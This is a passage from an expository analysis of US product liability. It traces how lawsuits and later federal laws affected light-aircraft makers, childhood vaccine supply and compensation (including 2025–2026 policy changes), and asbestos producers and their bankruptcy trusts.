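The second and third exceptions protect people who had not agreed to the bargain that pilots' organisations were making. The first has allowed at least one large claim, over a Bell helicopter built in 1976 that crashed in 1998, killing four people, after part of its tail rotor failed. In 1989 Bell had asked the FAA to approve a longer maintenance interval for the part, without disclosing at least five military crashes that involved it. A California appeals court let the case proceed.

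Beyer's Bonanza was about 23 years old when it broke up, so the Act would have blocked his family's suit unless an exception applied. Rodriguez thinks the first exception would have covered Beech's conduct. That seems likely but not certain. Government investigators had identified the weak tail in the 1950s, so the family would have needed to show that Beech had concealed something more, such as its internal comparison of the two tails.

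The Act helped makers far more with old aircraft than with new ones. Suppose again that an aircraft costs its maker $200 a year in liability for 30 years. The Act cuts the total from $6,000 to $3,600, but the savings begin only after 18 years, and at 8 percent interest they are worth less than $400 on the day of sale. Relief came quickly for the existing fleet. Aircraft built in 1978 passed the 18-year limit in 1996, when the average general aviation aircraft was about 28 years old.

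Lawsuits fell sharply. Rodriguez cites GAO's finding that the number of suits one manufacturer was defending fell from a peak of about 900 in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. This comparison begins more than a decade before the Act, and accidents also fell, from 3,233 in 1982 to 1,989 in 1998. Cessna's general counsel provided a better measure of the Act's effect, estimating in 1997 that the company was receiving fewer than half as many new suits a year as it had in the five years before the Act.

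The accident rate continued to fall, from 10.67 per 100,000 flight hours in 1983 to 6.56 in 2002, although opponents of the Act had predicted more accidents. The rate had been falling long before 1994, so this shows only that any harm was too small to reverse the trend. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok later tested the Act's effect on accidents more directly.

### A partial recovery

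Meyer announced Cessna's return to piston aircraft as soon as President Clinton signed the Act, and the company opened a new factory in Kansas in 1996. Piper emerged from bankruptcy in 1995. Its workforce grew from 43 to almost 1,400. Industry shipments tripled from 928 in 1994 to 2,816 in 2000, still only about 16 percent of the 1978 total.

Fear of lawsuits could also hold back improvements, as it did at Unison. Before 1985, the company had developed an electronic ignition system to replace magnetos, an old but reliable technology. It dropped the project for fear that lawyers would use the new system as evidence that the old one was defective. After the Act, Unison spent $3 million on development and $400,000 on equipment to bring the new system to market, and said it would not have done so without the Act.

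Other changes also helped the makers. Tarry and Truitt note that state and local governments gave Cessna free land, tax relief, $20 million in cash and subsidised training for its workers. They also suspect that Cessna had promised the Act's sponsors new jobs. The economy also grew strongly in the late 1990s. When GAO asked six experts what had caused the rise in production, they ranked the Act first, ahead of the economy and schemes that let companies share ownership of business aircraft. But one of the six worked for GAMA and another for the pilots' association, both of which had campaigned for the Act.

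Reform did not make aircraft much cheaper. The average price of a new piston aircraft rose 25 percent after inflation between 1994 and 1999. An average can rise because buyers choose better-equipped models, so comparing prices for a single model is more useful. Cessna's standard four-seat aircraft, the 172, cost $3,000 less in 1997 than in 1986 after inflation, according to the company's general counsel. If liability had been adding $70,000 or more to the price of each aircraft, a law that halved the number of new suits should have lowered prices more.

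New companies took a growing share of the market, starting with makers of kits of parts from which owners build their own aircraft. Between 1989 and 1992, before the reform, kits accounted for more new single-engine registrations than factory-built aircraft from the traditional makers. People evidently still wanted new light aircraft at the right price, and newcomers with no older aircraft in service could supply them. This is only partial evidence that liability for new aircraft was affordable, because owners do much of the building, which puts kit makers in a different legal position from Cessna.

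Cirrus is a better test. Its founders, the Klapmeier brothers, moved from kits to factory-built aircraft with FAA certification. They added a parachute that can lower the whole aircraft to the ground, although a novel safety device might attract lawsuits. Bolen thinks the Act probably encouraged them. The Act can't have saved them much money at first, since a new company has no 18-year-old aircraft. Cirrus led the industry in aeroplane shipments in the first half of 2026, according to *GAMA’s Latest Report Shows Strength in GA Shipments and Billings* (Daleo, 2026).

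The market remains small. *Piston aeroplane deliveries slump in Q2 2026* (Australian Flying, 2026) reports GAMA's count of 786 piston aircraft delivered, 3.1 percent fewer than a year earlier, while business jet deliveries rose 8.2 percent. The article gives this as the second-quarter count, but it probably covers the first half of the year, for which *Business Jets, Turboprops Lift Q2 GA Shipments* (Ryan, 2026) also reports a fall in piston deliveries. Even if 786 is a quarterly figure, that rate would amount to only about 3,100 aircraft a year, including those from foreign makers. American makers alone delivered about 14,000 piston aircraft in 1978.

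### How much of the collapse liability explains

Liability probably caused only a small part of the fall in sales up to 1985. The surplus of aircraft, fuel prices and the cost of credit are enough to explain a severe slump, and the industry had been through one before. The evidence supports Tarry and Truitt's conclusion that lawsuits made the decline deeper and perhaps longer, but were not its most important cause.

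Liability mattered more to Cessna's later decision to stop making piston aircraft. By 1986 the company was selling few of them at low margins, the cost of defending its old ones remained high, and it could earn more from jets. In a healthy market Cessna would probably have kept its piston lines despite the lawsuits. With fewer lawsuits, it might have kept a smaller operation going until demand improved. Meyer therefore overstated the case when he called liability the "sole reason", although it may well have been the deciding one.

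Piper is the clearest example of old claims blocking production. Bolen recalls that nobody wanted to buy the company out of bankruptcy, because a new owner would have inherited its liability for aircraft already sold, and buyers could not put a value on that. Piper came out of bankruptcy only after the Act had limited this liability.

The recovery gives a rough idea of how much liability reduced shipments. Between 1994 and 2000, annual shipments regained about 1,900 of the nearly 17,000 aircraft lost since 1978, or 11 percent. Some of that gain came from the strong economy and business jets, so the Act's share was smaller. Liability could still have done more permanent damage than this suggests, because some people who gave up flying in the 1980s never came back, and manufacturers had lost skilled workers and years of development.

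Whatever its cause, the halt in production was a poor way to protect pilots. Old aircraft, including the V-tail Bonanzas, kept flying, and people who might have bought new aircraft bought old ones instead. By GAO's 2001 report, the average American general aviation aircraft was about 27 years old.

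## Childhood vaccines before and after the US compensation fund

Lawsuits also threatened the supply of childhood vaccines, and Congress acted sooner there than it did for light aircraft. Vaccines are unusual because even perfectly made doses seriously harm a few people. The official comment on Section 402A protected makers in such cases if they gave a proper warning. Before the late 1960s, courts rarely held vaccine makers liable, and when they did, it was usually for a manufacturing failure, such as live virus in a polio vaccine that should have contained only killed virus. Two rulings then changed what counted as a proper warning.

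### Warnings that never reached the patient

In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a 39-year-old man caught polio after taking Albert Sabin's oral vaccine, which contains live, weakened virus, at a mass clinic. The Surgeon General had advised against giving one type of the vaccine to adults in mass campaigns. Wyeth had described the risk in the leaflet packed with the vaccine but not in its promotional material, and the pharmacist who dispensed the dose had not read the leaflet. Makers of prescription drugs normally have to warn only the doctor, but a federal appeals court decided this was not enough at a mass clinic, where no doctor weighed the risks for each person. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) notes that a Wyeth sales representative had helped with the campaign, so a maker could apparently avoid the same result by staying out of the clinics.

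Wyeth lost *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974) even though it had only filled an order for polio vaccine from the Texas health department, which sent the vaccine to a county clinic. A young girl vaccinated there developed polio. Experts testified that the virus in her body was probably a natural strain, since polio was spreading in the area, but the jury blamed the vaccine. The appeals court held that Wyeth should have warned the parents itself or made sure that the state did. It also presumed that the parents would have acted on a warning, although refusing the vaccine during an outbreak would have been more dangerous than accepting it. The court suggested that the girl could have taken Jonas Salk's killed-virus vaccine first, but no American company made it between 1968 and 1975.

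Judge John Minor Wisdom, who wrote the opinion, saw a strong argument for making manufacturers bear these rare losses and recover them through higher prices. In 1977 the same court went further in *Givens v. Lederle*. A paediatrician had vaccinated a child in his office, and the child's mother caught polio. The court held the manufacturer liable because a jury could find its warning to the doctor too vague.

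The National Research Council thought a sceptical lawyer might conclude that makers would have to pay for any harm a vaccine caused, whatever warning they gave. Most courts had not gone that far. Oklahoma's highest court refused to follow *Reyes*, and most states had no published rulings on vaccine injuries. But a company that sold vaccines in every state could not know which courts would adopt the harsher rule.

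### The swine flu programme

In January 1976 swine flu broke out at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one person died. The virus appeared identical to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, so the federal government planned to vaccinate nearly the whole population. Officials assumed vaccine makers would supply the vaccine for little more than it cost them. But the makers could not get insurance at a price they would accept, and they refused to carry the liability risk themselves, partly because there was little time for safety tests.

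In August Congress made the United States the only defendant in injury suits over the vaccine, although the government could recover its money from a maker that had been negligent or had broken its contract. The makers then delivered the vaccine. This is unusually direct evidence that liability can stop supply, because the government was already a willing buyer and the companies knew how to make flu vaccine. The makers' earlier refusal may also have been a bargaining position, since the National Research Council suspects that they welcomed a chance to complain to Congress about *Reyes*.

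About 45 million people received the vaccine, but the flu never returned. Roughly one recipient in 100,000 developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, although a later study put the rate at one in 200,000. The government agreed to pay anyone who developed the syndrome within ten weeks of vaccination, without requiring proof of fault. *Vaccines and Product Liability*, a 1985 article by the law professor Kitch, reports that the government received more than 4,000 claims and paid about 750 of them.

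The government had paid about $73 million by the end of 1983, or less than $2 per recipient. *Economic Aspects of Vaccine Innovation and Manufacturing*, a chapter of the same 1985 National Academies report, gives the American vaccine industry's 1976 sales as only $91 million, so one temporary programme could have cost the makers four-fifths of a year's sales. Private companies might have paid less than the government by contesting every claim, or more because they would have faced juries and punitive damages, which do not apply in suits against the federal government.

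The litigation also showed why insurers found the risk hard to price. The government refused to settle claims for other illnesses or for cases that began more than ten weeks after vaccination. It won nearly all of them, but six claimants still collected. One woman, whose doctors identified the syndrome six months after her vaccination, won $324,275. She relied on a biochemist whose theory several other courts had rejected, but the government's lawyer did not object to his testimony in time.

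### The whooping cough vaccine in the 1980s

The most serious supply crisis involved DTP, the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Its pertussis component was made of whole killed bacteria and often caused fever and swelling. From the late 1970s, parents and television programmes also blamed it for permanent brain damage. Families filed one suit over DTP in 1978 and 73 in 1984. The average claim rose from $10 million to $46.5 million, and the total claimed in 1984 was more than 20 times that year's sales.

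The sums plaintiffs claim are a poor guide to what makers pay, because a plaintiff can ask for almost any amount. Makers surveyed by the Institute of Medicine's committee reported defence costs of only about $500,000 per firm over the previous decade, although some left out the cost of their own staff lawyers. The suits were so threatening because the vaccine earned so little. Kitch calculates that three doses for each of 3 million children, at the old wholesale price of about ten cents, brought in $900,000 a year. In April 1984 an Idaho jury awarded more than that, $1,131,200, to one child in *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories*.

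The family in *Toner* argued that Eli Lilly had once sold a safer pertussis vaccine, Trisolgen, made from only parts of the bacterium. Lilly had stopped selling it in 1975 after a federal review panel questioned whether it worked. Two months after the *Toner* verdict, a Kansas jury awarded $10 million, including $8 million in punitive damages, to a father who said he had caught polio from his newly vaccinated son. His lawyers had argued that the country should be using Salk's vaccine instead of Sabin's. Each jury was in effect judging national vaccination policy after meeting one injured family.

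Kitch thought that switching to Salk's vaccine would increase American polio cases from about thirty a year to several thousand. The United States switched to an improved version of that vaccine in 2000, after polio had disappeared from the Americas, and the increase he expected did not happen. The vaccine the lawyers preferred therefore turned out to be a reasonable choice, though perhaps not in 1975, when the son received his dose. The Kansas Supreme Court overturned the award in 1986, while the verdict in *Toner* survived its appeal. Kitch disclosed that his father and brother were partners in the firm that defended Lederle's parent company in the Kansas case. He had also served on the Institute of Medicine's committee, so his account and its report are not independent.

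Three commercial suppliers sold DTP in early 1984. Wyeth and Connaught then suspended distribution, leaving Lederle as the only commercial source. That autumn one of Lederle's batches failed its tests, so federal advisers recommended using less of the vaccine until supplies recovered. Connaught resumed distribution in early 1985. The wholesale price had reached $2.80 by then, and the list price reached $11.40 in 1986.

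Schools required the vaccine, so makers could raise its price about a hundredfold and keep most of their customers. At $11.40 a dose, 9 million doses would bring in about $103 million a year, enough to pay 90 verdicts the size of the one in *Toner*. Actual revenue was lower because public health programmes paid less than list price, but buyers could probably still have covered the average cost of lawsuits. The greater danger was a ruling that would apply to every dose already given, because no price could reliably cover that liability.

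### What later science found about brain damage

A large British study had linked pertussis vaccine to serious neurological illness. Kitch, writing before the later research, inferred from it that the vaccine caused about thirty severe reactions a year in the United States. Doctors give DTP at two, four and six months, around the age when several severe childhood epilepsies first appear, so some children will by chance fall ill soon after a dose.

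The Institute of Medicine reviewed the research in 1991 and found the evidence consistent with a rare acute brain illness after DTP, but insufficient to show that the vaccine caused permanent damage. In 1994, after a ten-year follow-up of the British children, it accepted a link to lasting problems in those who had a serious acute illness within seven days of a dose. It said the vaccine might only have triggered symptoms in children who already had a disorder.

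Genetic tests have since supported that possibility. In a 2006 study, the Australian neurologist Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain damage had been blamed on a vaccine. Eleven had mutations in the gene SCN1A that cause a severe form of epilepsy. A fever after vaccination can set off the first seizure in such a child, so the parents' suspicion was understandable. The sample was small, but the results suggest that vaccine makers paid for many injuries the children would have suffered anyway.

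Losing the vaccine would have been far worse than keeping it. In Britain, fear of the same injury cut vaccination rates by more than half in the 1970s, and large whooping cough epidemics followed. The older vaccine did have faults, and American makers replaced it in the 1990s with one that contains only purified parts of the bacterium. The new vaccine causes fewer fevers, but its protection fades sooner.

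### Other reasons for the shrinking industry

Liability cannot explain most of the earlier departures. The National Academies found that more than half of American vaccine producers stopped production between 1968 and 1977. Six of those years came before *Reyes*, and nearly all of them before the first DTP suits. Makers also had commercial reasons to leave:

- Vaccines earned little. The whole industry had sales of about $170 million in 1982, and one successful drug could earn more in a year than all vaccines did in several. After inflation, vaccine sales had fallen by nearly half between 1970 and 1980.
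- Few vaccines had strong patents. Makers of 27 products held only two patents on the products themselves, which left room for competitors to drive prices down.
- Governments bought many of the doses and negotiated low prices for them. Official recommendations could also wipe out a product's market, as happened to Salk's vaccine after the government chose Sabin's for mass immunization in the 1960s.
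- Safety and effectiveness rules raised costs. To keep selling Trisolgen, Lilly would have had to pay for new clinical trials.

By early 1984 only six American companies held vaccine licences, and two of them made just one vaccine each. Merck was the only supplier of measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, which attracted far fewer lawsuits than the DTP vaccine. The industry would evidently have been small and concentrated even without the litigation.

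Lawsuits still gave the remaining companies a strong reason to leave. Drug companies told the Institute of Medicine's committee that vaccines made up 5 to 15 percent of their sales but about 40 percent of their liability claims and 60 percent of related costs such as insurance. A company could therefore remove much of its legal exposure by giving up a small part of its business, as Cessna could by concentrating on jets. Liability probably explains most of the DTP price rise, as economist Richard Manning later estimated, and most of the 1984 interruption. It was at most a contributing cause of the departures before 1977.

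### How the 1986 Act works

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act was a compromise between makers and families. In CIDRAP's *It’s time to fix vaccine injury compensation*, the law professor Dorit Reiss explains that makers were leaving because of lawsuits, while most of the families who sued were losing. The Act set up the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began taking claims in 1988. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a guide from a health policy research group, describes the process:

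1. The family files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims. It goes to one of eight special masters, officials who act much like judges. People often call this the vaccine court.
2. The special master checks the injury table, which now lists 14 injuries for 16 types of vaccine and the period in which the first symptom must appear. If the child's case matches an entry, the law usually presumes that the vaccine was the cause.
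3. If the injury is not on the table, the family must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it, using medical records or expert evidence. It never has to prove that anybody was at fault.
4. The programme pays medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, or $250,000 for a death. It normally pays the family's lawyer even if the claim fails.
5. The family can accept the decision, appeal or reject it. It can sue the maker only after going through this process.

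A tax on each dose pays for the programme. HRSA (2025), the health department agency that runs it, gives the rate as 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so a vaccine against three diseases carries a tax of $2.25. Everyone who buys a vaccine therefore shares the cost of the rare injuries. Judge Wisdom had also hoped to spread the cost through prices, but the tax is a known amount, and one verdict cannot bankrupt a maker.

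A family that does sue faces strict limits. The Act bars claims over side effects that were unavoidable even though the maker prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. It also removes the maker's duty to warn patients directly, which reverses the rule in *Reyes* for the vaccines the Act covers. In most cases, a maker that followed federal requirements does not have to pay punitive damages.

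The word "unavoidable" let plaintiffs argue that a better design would have avoided the injury. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine in 1992. About a month before her parents filed their petition, the health department removed her type of seizure disorder from the injury table, and the vaccine court rejected the claim. Her parents then sued, arguing that the company should have developed a safer vaccine. The Court ruled six to two that the Act pre-empts all claims over a vaccine's design. Justice Sotomayor dissented, objecting that this left nobody responsible for ensuring that companies kept up with better designs.

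### Prices, payments and makers since the Act

Lederle lowered its DTP price after the Act passed and attributed the reductions to the Act. Buyers did not keep the whole saving, because from 1988 the price included a tax of $4.56 on each DTP dose. Part of the liability cost had moved from the maker's price to the tax.

Many more families sought compensation than had ever sued. KFF counts 2,718 petitions in the 1991 fiscal year, mostly because of fears about DTP, compared with 73 DTP suits in 1984. Some of the increase came from older cases, since the Act allowed claims for pre-1988 injuries for a limited time. Petitions totalled 30,096 by August 2026, according to HRSA (2026). The court had decided 26,670 of them, finding 13,310 eligible for compensation and dismissing 13,360, and the programme had paid about $5.6 billion.

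These figures do not mean that vaccines injured 13,310 people. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) reports that about 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which the health department has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. KFF calculates that, counting every award, the programme compensated about two people per million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024.

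The Act probably prevented a mass tort over autism. Thousands of families filed petitions after reports, later shown to be false, that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella could cause autism. The vaccine court examined the theory in test cases, found no credible evidence for it and dismissed the backlog in 2011 and 2012. In the ordinary courts, some juries might have believed the theory, and the maker would have had to defend thousands of suits even if it won them all.

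The evidence on safety does not clearly favour either side in *Bruesewitz*. In 1985 Kitch complained that no company was seriously interested in paying to test safer pertussis vaccines, because any new product would bring new liability. Companies introduced a safer vaccine within about a decade of the Act, which fits his argument. But the lawsuits and bad publicity of the 1980s had also given them a reason to look for a replacement, and federal research helped them develop it.

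The Act kept some makers of childhood vaccines in business and stopped prices from spiraling, but few makers returned, and the industry did not recover to what it had been in the 1960s. Merck remained the only American supplier of measles vaccine until 2022, when regulators licensed a competitor from the British company GSK. Around the start of 2001 Wyeth, whose parent company had bought Lederle's, stopped making vaccines that protect against tetanus, including its newer version of DTP, and a national shortage followed. The Act covered those vaccines, so removing most of the liability had not made them worth producing for Wyeth. Litigation could still threaten vaccines the Act did not cover, such as one against Lyme disease that left the market in 2002.

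### Changes under Health Secretary Kennedy

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. That year he called the compensation programme "a morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption" and promised to overhaul it. KFF notes that he gave no evidence for the accusation. But the programme is slow. Petitions rose from an average of 466 a year in 2005–14 to 1,238 in 2015–25, and the law still limits the programme to eight special masters. Congress has never raised the $250,000 limits, which would be about three times as high if they had kept pace with inflation. Reiss supports a bill from Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, that would add special masters, raise the limits and give people five years to file instead of three.

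Kennedy can change the injury table without Congress, but he must give an expert commission at least 90 days to review a proposal and then allow 180 days for public comment. Adding injuries would not make manufacturers liable, but it could drain the fund, which held $4.66 billion in September 2025. That would cover roughly 11,800 more awards at the programme's average payment up to then of about $394,000. Adding a common condition such as autism could produce far more claims than that, in which case Congress would have to raise the tax or find other money.

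Changes to the vaccination schedule could affect vaccine makers more directly, because the programme covers only vaccines that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends for "routine administration" to children or pregnant women. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed every member of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC adopted a schedule that no longer recommends some vaccines, including those against influenza and rotavirus, for all children and instead leaves the choice to families and their doctors. A federal court suspended the new schedule in March, and the government appealed. In May President Trump ordered the CDC and its advisers to review the proposed changes and update the schedule as far as the law allows.

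The Congressional Research Service says it is legally unclear whether the affected vaccines would still count as routinely recommended if such a schedule takes effect. If they did not, injured children could lose access to the fund and makers could lose their protection from lawsuits, even though neither Congress nor the Supreme Court had changed the Act. In August 2026 the health department asked for public comments on the recommendation categories (HHS, 2026).

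The government is also changing how it looks for vaccine injuries. In 2025 the department revived a task force on safer childhood vaccines that the 1986 Act had created. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS revives childhood vaccine task force*, this came after Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group Kennedy had founded, paid for a lawsuit accusing him of neglecting his duty under the Act. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes an October 2026 plan for a clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. More reports could reveal real injuries that doctors now miss, but they could also include more coincidental illnesses, a problem that Kitch raised about the publicity over swine flu vaccine.

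A separate programme for public health emergencies covers COVID-19 vaccines. It also protects makers from lawsuits but is much less generous to claimants. By March 2026 it had decided 7,423 claims, mostly over COVID-19 vaccines, and found 135 eligible. The department planned to propose an injury table for these vaccines in November 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*. The lawyer Richard Hughes saw some benefit in a table, but warned that Kennedy might adopt a scientifically unsound one and then argue that no court could review it.

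Government policy can also threaten vaccine supply without involving liability. In August 2026 President Trump ordered that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella be split into three separate shots. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican, objected that more children would go unvaccinated (Benbrook and Cancryn 2026, *Trump’s vaccine order is counterproductive and ‘wrong on so many levels’*). Merck stopped selling the separate versions in the United States in 2009, so supplying them again would mean restarting production or finding another maker.

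KFF reports that some critics of Kennedy's plans fear drastic changes to the compensation programme would undermine the vaccine market. Vaccine makers have more to lose by leaving the market than they did in 1984. Pfizer's pneumococcal vaccines brought in more than $6 billion in 2024, compared with $170 million for the entire industry in 1982, and a company would probably defend a product like that in court. Companies are more likely to stop selling older vaccines that earn modest profits. Only Merck and GSK sell measles vaccine in the United States, so if either stopped, the country would again depend on a single supplier.

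## Asbestos: liability for a product that was already in decline

Companies that had sold asbestos paid most of their claims after Americans had almost stopped using it, whereas vaccine makers in the 1980s were sued over products they were still selling in large numbers. Asbestos is the commercial name for six minerals that form strong, heat-resistant fibres. Manufacturers put it in pipe insulation, cement pipes, floor tiles, roofing and brakes. By 1958 it had about 3,000 uses, according to *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003* (Virta, 2006). People who inhale the fibres can develop asbestosis (a progressive scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, or mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. These diseases often appear only decades after exposure.

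### What makers knew before the lawsuits

An English doctor described asbestosis in 1924 in a person who had woven asbestos textiles for twenty years. Doctors generally accepted the danger by the mid-1930s, and in 1938 the US Public Health Service documented it in textile factories and urged precautions. In 1945 researchers found only three cases among insulation workers in Navy shipyards and called the work relatively safe. But 95 percent of those workers had spent less than ten years in the trade, too short a time for the disease to show. In 1965 Irving Selikoff and colleagues studied workers with longer careers, examining 1,522 members of an insulators' union around New York. Almost half had signs of asbestosis, as did over 90 percent of those with more than forty years' experience.

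Asbestos makers could have known about asbestosis from the 1930s, although researchers did not firmly establish the link with lung cancer until around 1960. In the first successful suits, lawyers produced evidence that several large makers had known of the danger in the 1930s and hidden it from their employees, according to RAND's 2005 study *Asbestos Litigation*.

Few workers could act on this knowledge. Workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work without proof of fault, generally barred them from suing their employers. Many state courts started the time limit for suing a manufacturer at the worker's first exposure, so it ran out long before the worker fell ill. Workers who had handled many brands also could not show whose dust had caused their disease.

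### *Borel v. Fibreboard*

Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He testified that he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls" at the end of a day, and that he and his colleagues believed the dust dissolved in the lungs. He sued eleven insulation makers and died before the trial. A jury set his damages at $79,436. Four makers had already settled for a total of $20,902, and the six that lost at trial owed the remaining $58,534.

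In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit upheld an award to Borel's family against makers of asbestos insulation. Judge Wisdom, who wrote the *Reyes* opinion on polio vaccine a year later, held makers to the knowledge of an expert and ruled that they had to test their products and warn the workers who used them. None of the defendants had tested how its insulation affected insulators, and none had warned Borel. The jury had also found Borel careless, which ordinarily defeated a negligence claim at the time, so the award depended on strict liability.

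Under the ruling, a manufacturer could in principle have kept selling asbestos insulation with a proper warning. Judge Wisdom accepted that the insulation might be useful enough to justify its danger, but said that workers had a right to decide whether to take the risk.

Wisdom also addressed the difficulty of proving which maker's dust had injured Borel. Asbestosis builds up with each exposure, so the jury could find that every maker whose products Borel had used had caused some of his injury. Each maker was then liable for all of the harm unless it could show which part it had caused. This rule spared sick workers the impossible task of tracing their injuries to particular makers, but it put small suppliers at risk of paying other defendants' shares, the same risk Cessna faced.

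### Most asbestos was sold before most claims were paid

American asbestos consumption peaked in the year of the *Borel* ruling. The table's consumption figures come from Virta. The rest come from RAND, which estimated what defendants and their insurers spent on injury claims, including legal costs.

| Year | US consumption in the year (tonnes) | Total spent on claims to date ($ billion) | Asbestos defendants bankrupt to date |
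|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 803,000 | no estimate | 0 |
| 1982 | 247,000 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1985 | 162,000 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 1989 | 55,000 | 6.7 | 21 |
| 1995 | 22,000 | 27.1 | 30 |
| 2000 | 14,600 | 54.0 | 43 |
| 2002 | 6,850 | 70.4 | 63 |

Americans used 31.5 million tonnes of asbestos between 1900 and 2003, about 81 percent of it by the end of 1973 and 96 percent by the end of 1982. But by 1982, defendants and insurers had spent less than 1 percent of the $70 billion they would eventually spend on asbestos claims, so the payments came too late to influence decisions that companies had made decades before.

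About 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, and at least 73 defendants had gone bankrupt by mid-2004. The economist Michelle White put the number of bankruptcies at 85. Counts vary partly because some lists include subsidiaries separately. American claims could eventually cost $200 billion to $265 billion, according to the American Academy of Actuaries (2007).

### What ended the use of asbestos

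Lawsuits could have influenced sales even though the payments came late. A company reading *Borel* in 1973 could see that each new sale might bring a claim, and could stop selling before it had paid anything. But that incentive may have been small. Suppose a maker in 1975 expected one unit to lead to a $100 payment in 2005. At 8 percent interest, it could cover that payment by setting aside about $10 at the time of sale. Even a maker that foresaw the litigation correctly would have had to raise its price only a little, unless it expected awards to grow quickly. Its managers could also expect to retire before the claims arrived.

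Other explanations fit the early decline at least as well as liability does. Between 1951 and 1973, asbestos consumption rose only 11 percent while the economy more than doubled. Consumption fell by 28 percent in 1975, when a mill fire, a landslide and strikes cut production by about a third in Canada, which supplied most American asbestos. It partly recovered in 1976. The largest later drop came in 1980, when consumption fell from 564,000 to 356,000 tonnes. Much of the asbestos went into buildings, so the high interest rates that hurt aircraft sales probably contributed.

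Regulators were also acting by then. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited asbestos dust in workplaces in the early 1970s, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most sprayed-on asbestos insulation in 1973 and some pipe insulation soon afterwards. In *Calidria Asbestos*, a paper from the asbestos seller Union Carbide, Myers (1974) complained that articles on asbestos were often emotional or distorted, and said the attention had grown especially after the two agencies listed it as a hazard. Buyers were hearing bad news about asbestos before the litigation had cost manufacturers much.

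Asbestos use in heat insulation, the product in Borel's case, fell from 15,000 tonnes in 1977 to 1,000 in 1981. Use in brakes and similar parts fell by only 39 percent over the same years. Insulation makers had the most reason to fear lawsuits, but they were also subject to the EPA's bans, and brake makers had fewer good alternatives to asbestos. The difference between the products therefore does not settle whether lawsuits caused the decline.

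Substitutes made the decline possible. Glass fibre, plastic pipe and metallic brake pads replaced asbestos in different uses, and heat-resistant aramid fibre reached the market only in the 1970s. EARTH Magazine's *Mineral Resource of the Month* attributes the fall in American consumption to such substitutes, but their existence alone does not explain why manufacturers switched. Virta thinks they switched partly because of lawsuits and partly because of the health evidence.

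New Zealand offers a rough test of how much lawsuits mattered. It replaced most personal injury suits with a public compensation scheme in 1974, yet it had stopped using asbestos by 1990, when the United States still used 41,000 tonnes. Evidently, news of the disease could end a country's use of asbestos without American-style litigation. Lawsuits probably sped up the American decline, particularly from the late 1970s, but the same medical evidence prompted the suits, the regulations and the buyers' fears, so no one can measure their effects separately.

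The health evidence leaves little doubt that most uses of asbestos should have ended. One 1982 study projected about 229,000 deaths from asbestos-related cancer in the United States between 1985 and 2009, while another projected only about 40,000. RAND compared the higher study's mesothelioma projections with cancer registry data and found them close. For 1997, for example, the study projected 2,969 deaths, compared with an estimated 2,604 cases. Asbestos also prevented fires, and for some purposes it had no good replacement until late in the century. Abandoning it in 1940 would therefore have had much greater drawbacks than abandoning it in 1980, but warnings and dust control would have been worthwhile at either date.

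### Johns-Manville and the bankruptcy trusts

Johns-Manville, the largest producer of asbestos products, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in August 1982. It could still pay its debts, and the judge noted that it filed because it expected massive injury claims. Ordinary bankruptcy deals with known creditors, but many of the people Johns-Manville would owe did not yet know they were ill.

Manville's solution became the model for other companies, and Congress later wrote it into the bankruptcy code. Suits against a company stop while its bankruptcy case is open. The company negotiates a plan with lawyers for current claimants and with a separate representative for people who will fall ill later. If at least 75 percent of the current claimants vote for the plan and the court approves it, the company moves money, insurance and often its own shares into a trust. A court order then sends all present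 and future asbestos claims to the trust instead of the company. The Manville trust received assets worth more than $3 billion, including 80 percent of Manville's shares.

A claimant applies to the trust instead of suing. The trust assigns a set value to each disease and pays a percentage of it so that money remains for later claimants. If the trust values a disease at $100,000 and pays 5 percent, the claimant receives $5,000.

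The share of each claim that the trust paid fell because its planners had underestimated the number of claims. They expected 50,000 to 100,000 future claims and intended to pay them in full. The trust began paying in 1988, and within two years a judge had to halt nearly all payments. The trust resumed payments in 1995 at 10 percent and cut the rate to 5 percent in 2001, when its advisers expected at least 1.5 million more claims. Someone who applied early could receive twenty times as much as someone who applied later with the same disease. The trust later reduced payments further for less serious injuries and kept the 5 percent rate for serious ones.

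Trusts are cheap to run. RAND estimated that claimants kept about 70 percent of what the Manville trust spent, compared with 42 percent in the litigation as a whole. But trust payments can be so small that a sick person still gets far less than a court would have awarded.

Bankruptcy also did little to remove products from sale. Johns-Manville survived it, as did Owens Corning and the wallboard maker USG, which filed in 2000 and 2001 respectively and had other products to sell by then. Some smaller companies, such as Forty-Eight Insulations, sold all their assets to fund their trusts. Injury claims also drove Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants, into Chapter 11.

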